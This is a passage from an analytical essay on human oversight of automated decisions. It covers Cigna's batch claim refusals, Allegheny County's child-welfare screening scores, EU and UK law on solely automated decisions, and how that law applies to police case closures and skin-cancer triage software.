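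This wording suits PxDx better than a ban on AI would have, because it applies whether or not the list counts as AI. Fifty refusals signed in ten seconds would almost certainly fail it, since nobody can review them individually at that speed. A doctor who opened each claim for a few seconds and saw only the codes and the policy would be a harder case. The quoted provision does not require the doctor to read the patient's records, although it is hard to see how anyone could exercise independent judgement without them.

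Enforcement will depend on what insurers record. Arizona no longer requires the medical director to sign the letter refusing a prior authorisation, but insurers must keep a record of who was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. Like a signature, this record identifies someone to question but does not show that the person read anything. A regulator could check that only with logs of the time spent and the files opened. Maryland law requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible, and the state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply.

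### Who appeals, and what the reversals measure

A patient who gets a refusal knows about it, unlike a fraud victim whose report sits unread, and can appeal. Few do.

| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PxDx (Cigna's own estimate) | 5% | No figure |
| Health insurance claims, 2021 | Under 0.2% | No figure |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2023 | About 12% | Over 80% |
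| nH Predict (allegation in the lawsuit) | About 0.2% | About 90% |

The 2021 figure, which covers more than 49 million refused claims, comes from the health research organisation KFF, as cited by Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote SB 1120. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people on Medicare, refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests in 2023. It also reports that federal investigators found about 95% of appealed refusals of skilled-nursing stays ended in approval.

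The alarming reversal rates of 80% or 90% cover only the refusals that patients appealed, so they are not the error rate of all refusals. People with strong cases and helpful doctors are more likely to appeal, and the insurer may reverse a refusal because the clinic has since supplied missing records. Appeals are another source of selective labels. In the Medicare Advantage figures, patients appealed about 384,000 refusals and won at least 307,000 times, so plans reversed about a tenth of all their refusals. Nobody knows how many of the other 2.8 million would have been upheld on appeal.

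The PxDx figures may also leave out some corrections, because a clinic that resubmits a claim with a new code has not appealed. A patient can also appeal and wrongly lose. In 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna's refusal was signed by the medical director who had 121,000 refusals in two months. Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Cigna paid only after an independent reviewer ruled in his favour, seven months after the test. Few patients would persist that long over a bill of that size, and Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that insurers know many will grumble and pay.

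An insurer could directly measure how often it wrongly refuses claims by having independent doctors review the full records for a sample of refusals. Reviewing 400 refusals would give the error rate to within five percentage points. At $300 a review, the audit would cost $120,000, a twentieth of what Cigna expected to save each year on the nerve test alone.

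## Child-protection calls where staff could overrule the score

Cigna's doctors could formally reject the refusals they signed in batches, but there is little sign that they did. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, regularly disagree with their software. Since August 2016, the people who take calls about suspected child neglect have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a score from 1 to 20. They and their supervisors then decide whether to "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family's home, or screen it out.

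Staff have this choice only for some reports, because state law requires the county to investigate every allegation that meets the legal definition of abuse. The other reports, most of which allege neglect, such as a parent's drug use or a home unfit for children, made up 85% of those studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract and still work with the county, so they have an interest in how well it performs.

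A child may stay in danger if staff screen out a report, while an investigation intrudes on a family that may have done nothing wrong. Before the tool, screeners could look up a family's records but had little guidance on how to weigh them. They screened in almost half of the lowest-risk reports and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones, according to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

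### What the score predicts

The current version estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report. The software looks up everyone named in the report, including parents, other children in the home and the alleged perpetrator. It uses earlier child-protection reports, records from the courts, the jail and other county services, and the child's birth record, but it does not use race as an input.

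Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". But the score predicts removal, which officials and a judge decide, so it partly predicts what the authorities will do, as Kent's model did for assaults. It can also miss harm that never reaches a court. Families who have used public services leave more records for the software to count than families who have paid for help privately.

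The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and screeners saw whichever of the two scores was higher. The county dropped that prediction because people make repeat reports for reasons other than serious abuse.

The screener sees one score per report, the highest for any child in the home, so larger families tend to get higher scores. In the first version, each point on the scale covered about 5% of children, so about 15% scored 18 or more. If two siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one reached 18 would be 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. Siblings share many records, so the real effect is smaller.

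### Where the score sets the default

Under the rules the county published in April 2024, the software selects a decision in advance for some combinations of score and age. Staff have to change that decision if they disagree, so the tool is not purely advisory.

| | Low-risk protocol | High-risk protocol | All other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 to 12 | 18 to 20 | Any |
| Children | All aged 7 or over | At least one under 16 | Any |
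| What the screener sees | A label without the score | A label without the score | The score |
| Default | Screen out | Screen in | None |
| To depart from the default | No special approval | A supervisor's approval | Not applicable |

Rittenhouse and colleagues give the same score ranges as the most recent ones. In October 2026, the county's web page still described the tool as in use.

The low-risk protocol is the closest the county comes to automatic closure. When it began in November 2018, it applied only to reports that scored below 10 and involved no child under 12, about 4% of the total, but the county widened it in October 2019. A rushed screener could leave the default in place, and the label does not show whether the score was 1 or 12. But a person has already taken the call and looked at the records, and anyone who is worried can screen the report in without special permission.

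Under the high-risk protocol, closing a call without an investigation takes extra work. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) explains that in the tool's first years, supervisors also had to document their reasons. They still screened out 21% of the children with a high-risk flag. An earlier study, which the county cites, found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the flags, and another study found 34%. The studies covered different periods and counted cases differently, but all three figures are high enough to show that supervisors did not automatically follow the flags, though not whether they overrode the right ones.

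### Wrong scores on the screen

During the tool's first year and a half, a computer fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so the software calculated some scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. Most scores were still correct or close to it, but a few were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores staff should have seen for 11,802 reports up to December 2017, then compared the staff's decisions with the displayed and corrected scores. They point out that it would be unethical to introduce such errors deliberately as an experiment.

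De-Arteaga and colleagues first checked that staff were using the tool, since its errors could not have affected staff who ignored it. After the tool was introduced, staff still screened in about 45% of reports, but their choice of reports changed. They screened in 71% of the reports that qualified for a high-risk flag, up from 58% before.

Staff screened in 66% of the reports shown with a high-risk flag, and 57% of those where the flag was wrong. This is a modest difference in the right direction, but staff still sent investigators to most of the wrongly flagged families.

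Staff did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They were about as likely to screen in a report that should have had a high-risk flag whatever score they saw, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

The investigators' findings suggest that these were good decisions. Investigators never see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly. Among the families it investigated in the 11-to-15 range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

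Suppose the county had screened reports by score alone, with a threshold that sent the same 45% to investigators. That threshold would probably have been above 15, because more than half of the children were in reports that scored 15 or higher. Of every 100 reports that were wrongly shown a low score of 11 to 15, staff screened in nearly 60, and about 30 of the families ended up with an open case. The threshold would have closed all 100 reports, and those 30 families would have waited until somebody reported them again. It would also have sent an investigator to every family wrongly flagged as high-risk, while staff spared 43% of them an investigation.

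This is strong evidence for keeping people involved, but screeners were well placed to catch this fault. The calculation left out the family's history, while screeners could still look up the correct records on their computers. If someone had entered a false record in the database, both the score and the screener's judgment could have been wrong. The study also defines an error as a score that differs from the one the tool should have produced, so it does not test whether staff notice when a correctly calculated score is wrong about the child.

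Staff could have made these decisions without suspecting the software, simply by relying mainly on the call and the records. The wrong scores kept appearing until December 2017. The county might have found the fault sooner if it had looked for patterns in the disagreements, because staff were repeatedly screening in low-scoring families with long histories.

### The racial gap with and without staff

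Cheng and colleagues estimated how the tool would have treated Black and white families without staff, assuming that it would screen in every report scoring 15 or more, the range labelled high risk on screen. Between 2016 and 2018, it would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

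The county then told the researchers that some of their data were unreliable and sent a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the full analysis with the corrected data. The last row of the table uses its counts of children with the high-risk flag.

| Share screened in (corrected data) | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
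|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, threshold 15 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| High-risk flag alone | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The corrected data still supported the main finding, but not a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the score alone was right 4.5 percentage points more often than staff with the tool. In the corrected data, it was right 2 points less often (48.4% compared with 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

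The corrected data also make the 17.9-point gap harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 partly because it would have produced about as many investigations as staff did. In the corrected data, it would have screened in about 59% of Black and white children, while staff screened in 47%. A threshold that matched the staff's rate would lie between 15 and the high-risk flag, so the gap would probably be between 12 and 18 points, still well above 7.

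Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the exercise is "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to run without people. They compare the office's decisions before and after staff began using the tool. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Among the highest-scoring reports, it removed 65% of the gap that remained after adjusting for the allegations and other features of the report.

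These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that staff narrowed the gap the score alone would have produced, because the two teams used different baselines. The tool seems to have narrowed the gap that existed when staff made decisions without it. The corrected data in the table show almost no change from before the tool, but they count children instead of reports and cover a shorter period.

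The improvement was also less certain than the county's account suggests. The overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then widened again, although the reduction lasted among high-scoring reports. The county's 2024 paper relied on an earlier draft, which estimated that the tool removed 83% of the gap among the highest-scoring reports and 73% of the gap in removals from home. The published figures are 65% and 48%, and the second could be due to chance.

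A gap in investigations may reflect differences in the children's circumstances rather than unfairness, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also compared children with the same estimated risk of later removal from home. The gap fell from about 9 or 10 points to between 6 and 7, but neither the tool nor the staff eliminated it.

### Children whose reports staff screened out

Human reviewers still miss some cases. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a miss whenever staff screened out a report and a child in it was removed from home within six months. After staff began using the tool, misses fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of all reports involving white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children.

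Those percentages include the reports that staff screened in. Dividing by the screened-out reports alone gives a false omission rate of roughly 2% for white children and 5% for Black children. The true rates are probably higher, because a child in danger counts as a miss only if the authorities hear about the family again and a judge acts within six months.

Nearly all of the improvement came from high-scoring reports, which staff now investigate by default. Before the tool, staff could screen out any of these reports without having to override a default, and some of those decisions were bad. Making high-scoring reports harder to dismiss can therefore protect children, as long as someone can still dismiss a report when its score is wrong.

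Less published evidence exists on the wider low-risk protocol. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises a Stanford study of its first 17 months. Low-risk children became less likely to face an investigation, as the county intended. The researchers also wanted to learn what happened to children after staff screened out their reports, but the summary gives no separate result for these children.

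### The case against relying on discretion

Automation bias can lead a person to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it (an error of omission) or to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (an error of commission). De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research linking both errors to complex tasks and time pressure, which are common in a busy call centre. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to ignore good advice after seeing the software make mistakes.

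Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they tended to be indifferent to the scores rather than defer to them. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they explained that it relied too much on the past or lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision. Keeping to their own judgement would protect a family when the score was wrong, but it would also stop an accurate score from correcting a worker's mistake.

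*Better Together?* reports an experiment in Colorado that randomly determined whether staff could see a score. Access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that fewer children went to hospital with injuries, perhaps because the score let staff concentrate on other details of the report. The experiment varied access to the score, not its accuracy, so it cannot show whether staff would catch a wrong recommendation, which the Allegheny fault tests more directly.

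People may also override a score for some groups more than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The racial gap in jail rates grew as a result. In Maryland, judges tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly high, but followed mistakenly low ones for violent offences. The Allegheny staff were better at catching scores that were too low. People evidently correct different errors in different places, so an organisation cannot assume that its own staff will correct the errors that matter most.

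In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green makes the broader argument that people cannot reliably prevent the harm algorithms do, and that rules requiring oversight make matters worse by giving agencies a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed tool on the grounds that a person will check it, and then avoid responsibility when the tool causes harm.

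The computer fault is a counterexample to the first part of his argument, at least for scores that were too low. The second part is harder to answer. A screener can correct one family's score, but she cannot decide whether the tool should predict removal from home or which records the county should use. WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) reported that federal officials were examining whether the tool could discriminate against families with disabilities. Staff discretion is a poor safeguard against such discrimination, because a screener who does not know which facts raise the score cannot tell when a disability has raised it.

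The county's best reply is that people were making serious mistakes before the tool existed. In an article on the Pulitzer Center's website, Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, said workers should not have to make as many as 16,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". This is a good argument for giving workers a score, but it does not address Green's concern that the workers' presence might excuse a bad score.

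### What staff need in order to disagree

Being able to overrule the score protects a family mainly when the screener has information that the software lacks. A caller may report that a child has no food today, or that a dangerous relative moved out last month. The score comes from administrative records, which may contain neither fact. According to interviews summarised by Allegheny County DHS, screeners used such details to work out what was happening in a family before deciding whether to trust the score.

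Screeners also need practice in deciding without a score. The screeners in the study of the fault had all learned to do this before 2016, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well. After ten years, the county may have many screeners who have never worked without the tool. The dermatologists who gave second reads of skin lesions had years of separate training. The county could give new staff this practice by having them record a decision on some reports before they see the score.

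Staff still need time to consider both the call and the records, which limits how much time an advisory score can save. One study in Colorado estimated that a screening tool cut the time spent on each report by about 5%. Automatic closure saves nearly all of the time on each case it closes, so a manager who needs large savings will be tempted to remove human review or shorten it until it is a formality.

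In the interviews the county summarises, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They did not know how it calculated the score, and some reran it with slightly different details to find out. They also felt the county discounted their feedback.

Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners do not hear what happened to the families they screened in or out, except in rare cases when a child dies or nearly dies. A screener may therefore learn of a child she should have protected, but not of the many families she was right to leave alone. Over time, that could make her reluctant to overrule a high score. The county already has much of the information it would need to correct this, and could show each screener what investigators found when she screened in a low-scoring report and whether anyone reported the family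 again after she screened out a high-scoring one.

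## The credit score ruling and the law on automated decisions

Allegheny County set its own rules on how far staff could depart from a score. Organisations in the European Union have less freedom, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software alone makes about people. In December 2023, in a case about a refused loan, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, rejected the argument that an organisation avoids this restriction if its software only produces a number and somebody else decides.

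### A score from one company, a refusal from another

In the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had turned down a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA forecasts for its clients how likely people are to repay. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the individual factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

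Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges saw a gap in the law, because people are entitled to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision only from whoever makes it. If that was the lender, SCHUFA had no duty to explain its formula, and the lender could not explain it even if required to, because it did not have the formula. The judges asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

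The Court held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under the GDPR when the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and the Court read the word broadly enough to cover calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, a score that is too low leads to refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if the law treated the score as mere preparation, companies could avoid the rules by having one company calculate the score and another act on it.

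The Court held that the decision was made when the score was produced, so it did not have to examine what the bank's staff did afterwards. Even if a loan officer signed every refusal, as Cigna's doctors did, the decision that mattered had already been made. The ruling therefore helps against the practice Binns and Veale described, in which an early automated step rules out an outcome before any person is involved.

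The ruling's reach is less certain. The Court gave no figure for how closely a client must follow a score. If a bank's staff regularly lent to people with low scores, producing the score might not be a decision at all. The same score could then be a decision when one client receives it and only information when another does, and the credit agency may not know which. The case also involved two companies, whereas a police force or hospital that scores its own cases has both the formula and the outcome, so it cannot blame someone else for a missing explanation. A claimant could still argue that a police force was avoiding the rules by calling its score advice, but accepting that argument would extend the ruling.

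Credit scoring could still be legal after OQ won on this point, but SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions in the GDPR. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law supplied one, because the relevant statute regulates the use of a score but not its production. The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges.

### What a scorer has to explain

In a second credit case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). In February 2025 the Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision.

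The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, according to a passage quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German privacy blog. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, since few customers could follow it. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

The hypothetical housing office could meet that standard with a short letter. It would tell the tenant that her complaint scored three points when it needed four, that a photograph would have added the missing point, and that the scoring table gave no points for her comments. She would then know how to get an inspector, and that no one had read her comment about the water behind the socket.

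SCHUFA can no longer refuse outright to explain a credit score by citing trade secrets. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that considers part of the explanation secret must take the matter to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The customer may still not see the full explanation.

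### Article 22 in parts

Both cases depend on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU called this a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if the person affected never objects. This matters for automatic closure because many people affected do not know they have anything to object to.

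The word "decision" is broad, but both rulings concerned actions. In each case, one company had sent a bad score and another had refused a contract. Neither ruling settles whether an organisation makes a decision when it leaves a request unanswered. A claimant can argue that indefinite silence has the same result as a refusal for the person waiting. The organisation can answer that treating every silence as a decision would make every unread email a decision.

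A decision can be "solely" automated even if a human took part in the process. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers all the relevant data. Courts do not have to follow the guidelines, but batch signatures like those that former Cigna staff described would clearly not meet this standard. By the same reasoning, a manager who sets a threshold is not involved in each decision that follows. The manager of the housing office, for example, never considered any particular tenant.

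A legal effect changes someone's rights, as when an authority ends a benefit. A similarly significant effect is harder to define. The preamble gives refused credit and automated recruitment as examples, and the guidelines add decisions that affect access to health services. None of these examples depends on whether the person deserved a different answer. If a bank automatically refuses a loan to someone who could never have repaid it, the decision still significantly affects her.

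An organisation may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. It must then let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result. If the organisation relies on a law, that law must provide these protections. Decisions based on health data and other sensitive information need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

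These protections apply after the decision is made. A lender that fits one of the exceptions can refuse 10,000 applications without anyone reading them, as long as applicants who object can have a person review the refusal. The human review in Article 22 is therefore more like an appeal, which few people make, than like the second reads that dermatologists gave the cases DERM discharged.

### The Digital Omnibus

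In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewrite would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It also objected to a change in the contract exception. An applicant can currently argue that automation was not "necessary" for her contract because an employee could have made the decision, and the proposal would remove that argument.

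Both versions contain the same exceptions, so the move from prohibition to permission would matter mainly in doubtful cases. An organisation facing a prohibition has to show that it fits an exception, whereas under a permission the applicant may have to show what the organisation did wrong.

National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, accepted only part of this. The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition with limited exceptions but adopts the Commission's looser reading of "necessary". Its June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive.

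The governments had expected to agree in June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a notice from a Czech industry association. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that they had reached a common position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The two sides can negotiate only after the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Until they finish, Article 22 remains as it was when the Court decided the SCHUFA case.

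Lenders and insurers would gain most from a looser contract exception. It would do little for a public hospital, which seldom treats patients under a contract, and nothing for the police, whose criminal investigations come under a separate EU directive.

### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems rather than individual decisions. It classes some uses as high-risk, including credit scoring and sorting emergency calls. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. This duty does not clearly require anyone to read each case, so an organisation could argue that monitoring the system's overall results is enough.

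A system on the list is exempt from most of these duties if it only prepares for an assessment and does not materially influence the outcome. This resembles SCHUFA's defence that it merely supplied information. However, the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and the Court treated credit scoring as profiling. The exemption suits software that checks whether an application is complete better than software that predicts how the applicant will behave. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* reports that in March 2026 the governments wanted registration to include even systems that the developers considered exempt, which would let outsiders see who was claiming the exemption. A points table that people drew up themselves, like the housing office's, probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

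None of this applies yet. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The EU adopted this part of the Omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

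The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows a platform to use software alone to reject a user's report about a post. If the user complains, Article 20(6) already requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". A user in the EU whose report Meta closed unread could therefore insist on some human involvement if she learned of the closure and complained.

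The same article expressly covers a platform's decision "whether or not" to remove a post, so leaving the post online counts as a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such wording. A fraud victim could cite the comparison to argue that EU law already lets people contest inaction. The police could reply that the missing wording suggests legislators did not intend Article 22 to cover inaction.

### The United Kingdom's 2025 Act

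Know Fraud, Kent's assault tool and DERM are all British systems. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but its courts do not have to follow rulings that the Court of Justice has made since the end of 2020. Lawyers can therefore cite the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments in a British court, but the judge may accept or reject their reasoning.

British law has since moved further from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, and its main data protection changes, including new rules on automated decisions, took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Another firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), says the new rules permit automated decisions with safeguards, except where sensitive data are involved. EDRi had feared roughly the same change in the EU.

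| | EU: GDPR Article 22 | UK: general rules | UK: police and other law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Permitted with safeguards | Permitted with safeguards |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | Legal or similarly significant | Legal or similarly significant, and adverse |
| If sensitive data are used | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority together with a substantial public interest | Explicit consent or legal authority |
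| Telling the person | When collecting the data and on request | Information about the decisions taken | Information about the decisions taken, with exemptions |

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act sets no minimum reading time and does not list what a reviewer must see, although ministers may make regulations on what counts. Guidance that the ICO, the data protection regulator, wrote for the earlier law is still a sensible starting point. Its test is whether a person reviews the result before it takes effect and has the discretion to change it. A person who only types in the data does not make a process less automated.

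The safeguards require an organisation to inform people about the automated decisions it has taken about them and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The police may withhold these safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A force that kept its automatic closures secret on those grounds would therefore need staff to review the closed cases, and would lose the time the software had saved.

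The police rules were stricter while Know Fraud was closing reports. From May 2018 until February 2026, a force could make a significant decision by software alone only if a law required or authorised it, and the force had to notify the person in writing. If closing fraud reports unread counted as such a decision, the police needed a legal basis for it and should have told the victims.

### Was an unread fraud report a decision?

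Whether a human was involved is the easy part of the question, because no reviewer saw a report that scored 14 under Know Fraud's matrix and met none of the extra rules.

The government denies that a computer dismissed any reports, which amounts to arguing that there was no decision. An unread report could indeed still join a network. But the bureau also gave cases an official outcome and eventually sent many victims a letter, which is hard to describe as anything but an answer. The bureau probably made a decision when it filed the case or wrote to the victim, but it is doubtful whether it made one about a report that stayed in the database unread.

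The police could also point out that, unlike a credit score, the matrix did not evaluate the person affected, the victim, but measured how easily they could trace the offender. This is only a partial answer, because the rules cover automated processing in general, of which profiling is only one kind, and the report contained a lot of the victim's own data.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that closing the report significantly affected the victim. A victim has no general right to an investigation, so a legal effect would be difficult to show. On average, a victim also lost little when nobody read the report, because the shares Scholes found at each stage imply that a report read by a reviewer had about a 7% chance of a recorded outcome. Even allowing for missing results, this is far from the near certainty of refusal in the SCHUFA case.

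European law treats the refusal of a loan as significant, even though it leaves the applicant where she started. The police might also argue that filing away a report has no "adverse" effect because the victim is no worse off than before, but the same argument would apply to the loan refusal.

For some victims the loss was much greater than the average suggests. In the debit-card thefts that Which? described, a local force took the case and an arrest followed. The law concerns the effect on the particular person, but the bureau could not know which victims had lost something valuable without reading their reports. A judge could treat the loss of any human assessment as significant in itself, which would help fraud victims a great deal. Alternatively, a judge could require each victim to show what a reviewer would have found, which few could do.

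### An assault case closed on a prompt

In Kent, someone always looked at the case because the tool needed answers to its eight questions. The dispute would be over whether that person took part in the decision or only supplied data for it.

Answering the questions took more judgement than typing in an account number, because the user had to assess whether the CCTV footage was useful and whether a witness was cooperative. Each answer affected the score. But the user never saw the score, and a low-scoring case that raised no other concern went straight to filing. Under the ICO's guidance, a person who has the relevant facts but only carries out the recommendation is not meaningfully involved.

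The most useful evidence would be how often Kent's users overrode the tool, but that figure is missing. If they overrode it as often as Allegheny County's supervisors overrode theirs, it would be hard to deny that people were making the decisions. If they almost never did, a victim could use the reasoning of the SCHUFA case to argue that the score had already determined the outcome. The cases that went to a supervisor are easier to defend as human decisions, at least if the supervisor had time to consider them.

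A victim would also have to prove a significant effect. Kent has better evidence against one than the fraud bureau does, because the police solved very few of the low-scoring cases in the randomised test. For most victims, closure took away very little chance of seeing the attacker charged or cautioned. But a victim who needed protection from someone likely to attack again could still have lost something important that the number of solved cases would not show.

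### A patient discharged by software

A hospital that lets DERM discharge patients from the urgent cancer pathway without a second read has the weakest argument that the law on automated decisions does not apply. The discharge is an act, and the hospital confirms it in a letter. The nurse who took the photographs did not assess them, and no other clinician looked at them. If a dermatologist reviews each discharge and can reverse it, as second readers often did, the decision is not solely automated.

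Under the European guidelines, access to health services is significant whether or not the patient turns out to be ill. The hospital could argue that most discharged patients receive good news. Perhaps 1 in 200 has skin cancer, a smaller chance of losing something than the fraud victim's 7%, but a missed melanoma can be fatal. It is not obvious why losing access to a dermatologist should count in itself when losing access to a detective might not. The most likely reason is that patients are entitled to care in a way that victims are not entitled to an investigation.

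Photographs of a patient's skin in a cancer clinic are health data, so the relaxed British rules do not apply. Hospitals usually process such data on the ground that it is necessary for care, but that ground does not allow software alone to make a significant decision. For that, the hospital needs either explicit consent or both legal authority and a substantial public interest.

NICE already requires informed consent for DERM, but the consent form has to cover both the medical procedure and the automated decision based on the patient's data, because agreeing to the first does not automatically mean agreeing to the second. The patient must also consent freely, which could depend on how long the wait for a dermatologist was and how much reason the patient had to worry.

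### Contesting a closure nobody announced

The organisation itself judges whether the right to contest applies. If it believes that a closure is not a "decision", or that the effect is not significant, it will not tell the person that software closed her case. She then has no reason to ask for human intervention, and nobody tests whether the organisation was right. A regulator can investigate without a complaint from her, but it must first learn about the practice.

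A person who suspects automatic closure can request her data. Under the GDPR and the general British rules, the organisation must tell her whether it made a significant decision about her by software alone and, if so, explain the logic. She might also ask whether anybody read her case before it was closed, a factual question the organisation can answer whatever its view of the law. The right of access to police data, however, does not include an explanation of automated decisions, so a crime victim depends on the police force's separate duty to inform her.

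British organisations have also had to follow new rules on handling data protection complaints since 19 June 2026, as Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* notes. Such a complaint can establish how an organisation used someone's data, but it does not oblige the police to investigate a crime. Police forces run a separate scheme in which victims can ask for a review of a decision not to prosecute, but it applies only after officers have identified and interviewed a suspect, which had not happened for fraud victims whose reports went unread.

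Human intervention would help little if the reviewer saw only the information the software had used. A fraud victim who had left out the thief's account number would get the same answer from a person as from Know Fraud. The right to make representations would help her more, because she could add the number or explain that the payments took place in shops with cameras.

Telling people that their cases were closed automatically need not undo the savings. Cigna estimates that patients appeal 5% of PxDx refusals. If the bureau had told the victims behind all 181,496 reports that went unread in the year to March 2018, and 5% had asked for a person to read theirs, reviewers would have had about 9,100 more reports to read, an increase of 8%. Crime victims might well ask more often than patients with a small bill. If half of them had asked, the bureau would have learned how many people had assumed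 that somebody was reading their reports, but reviewers would have had 80% more to read.
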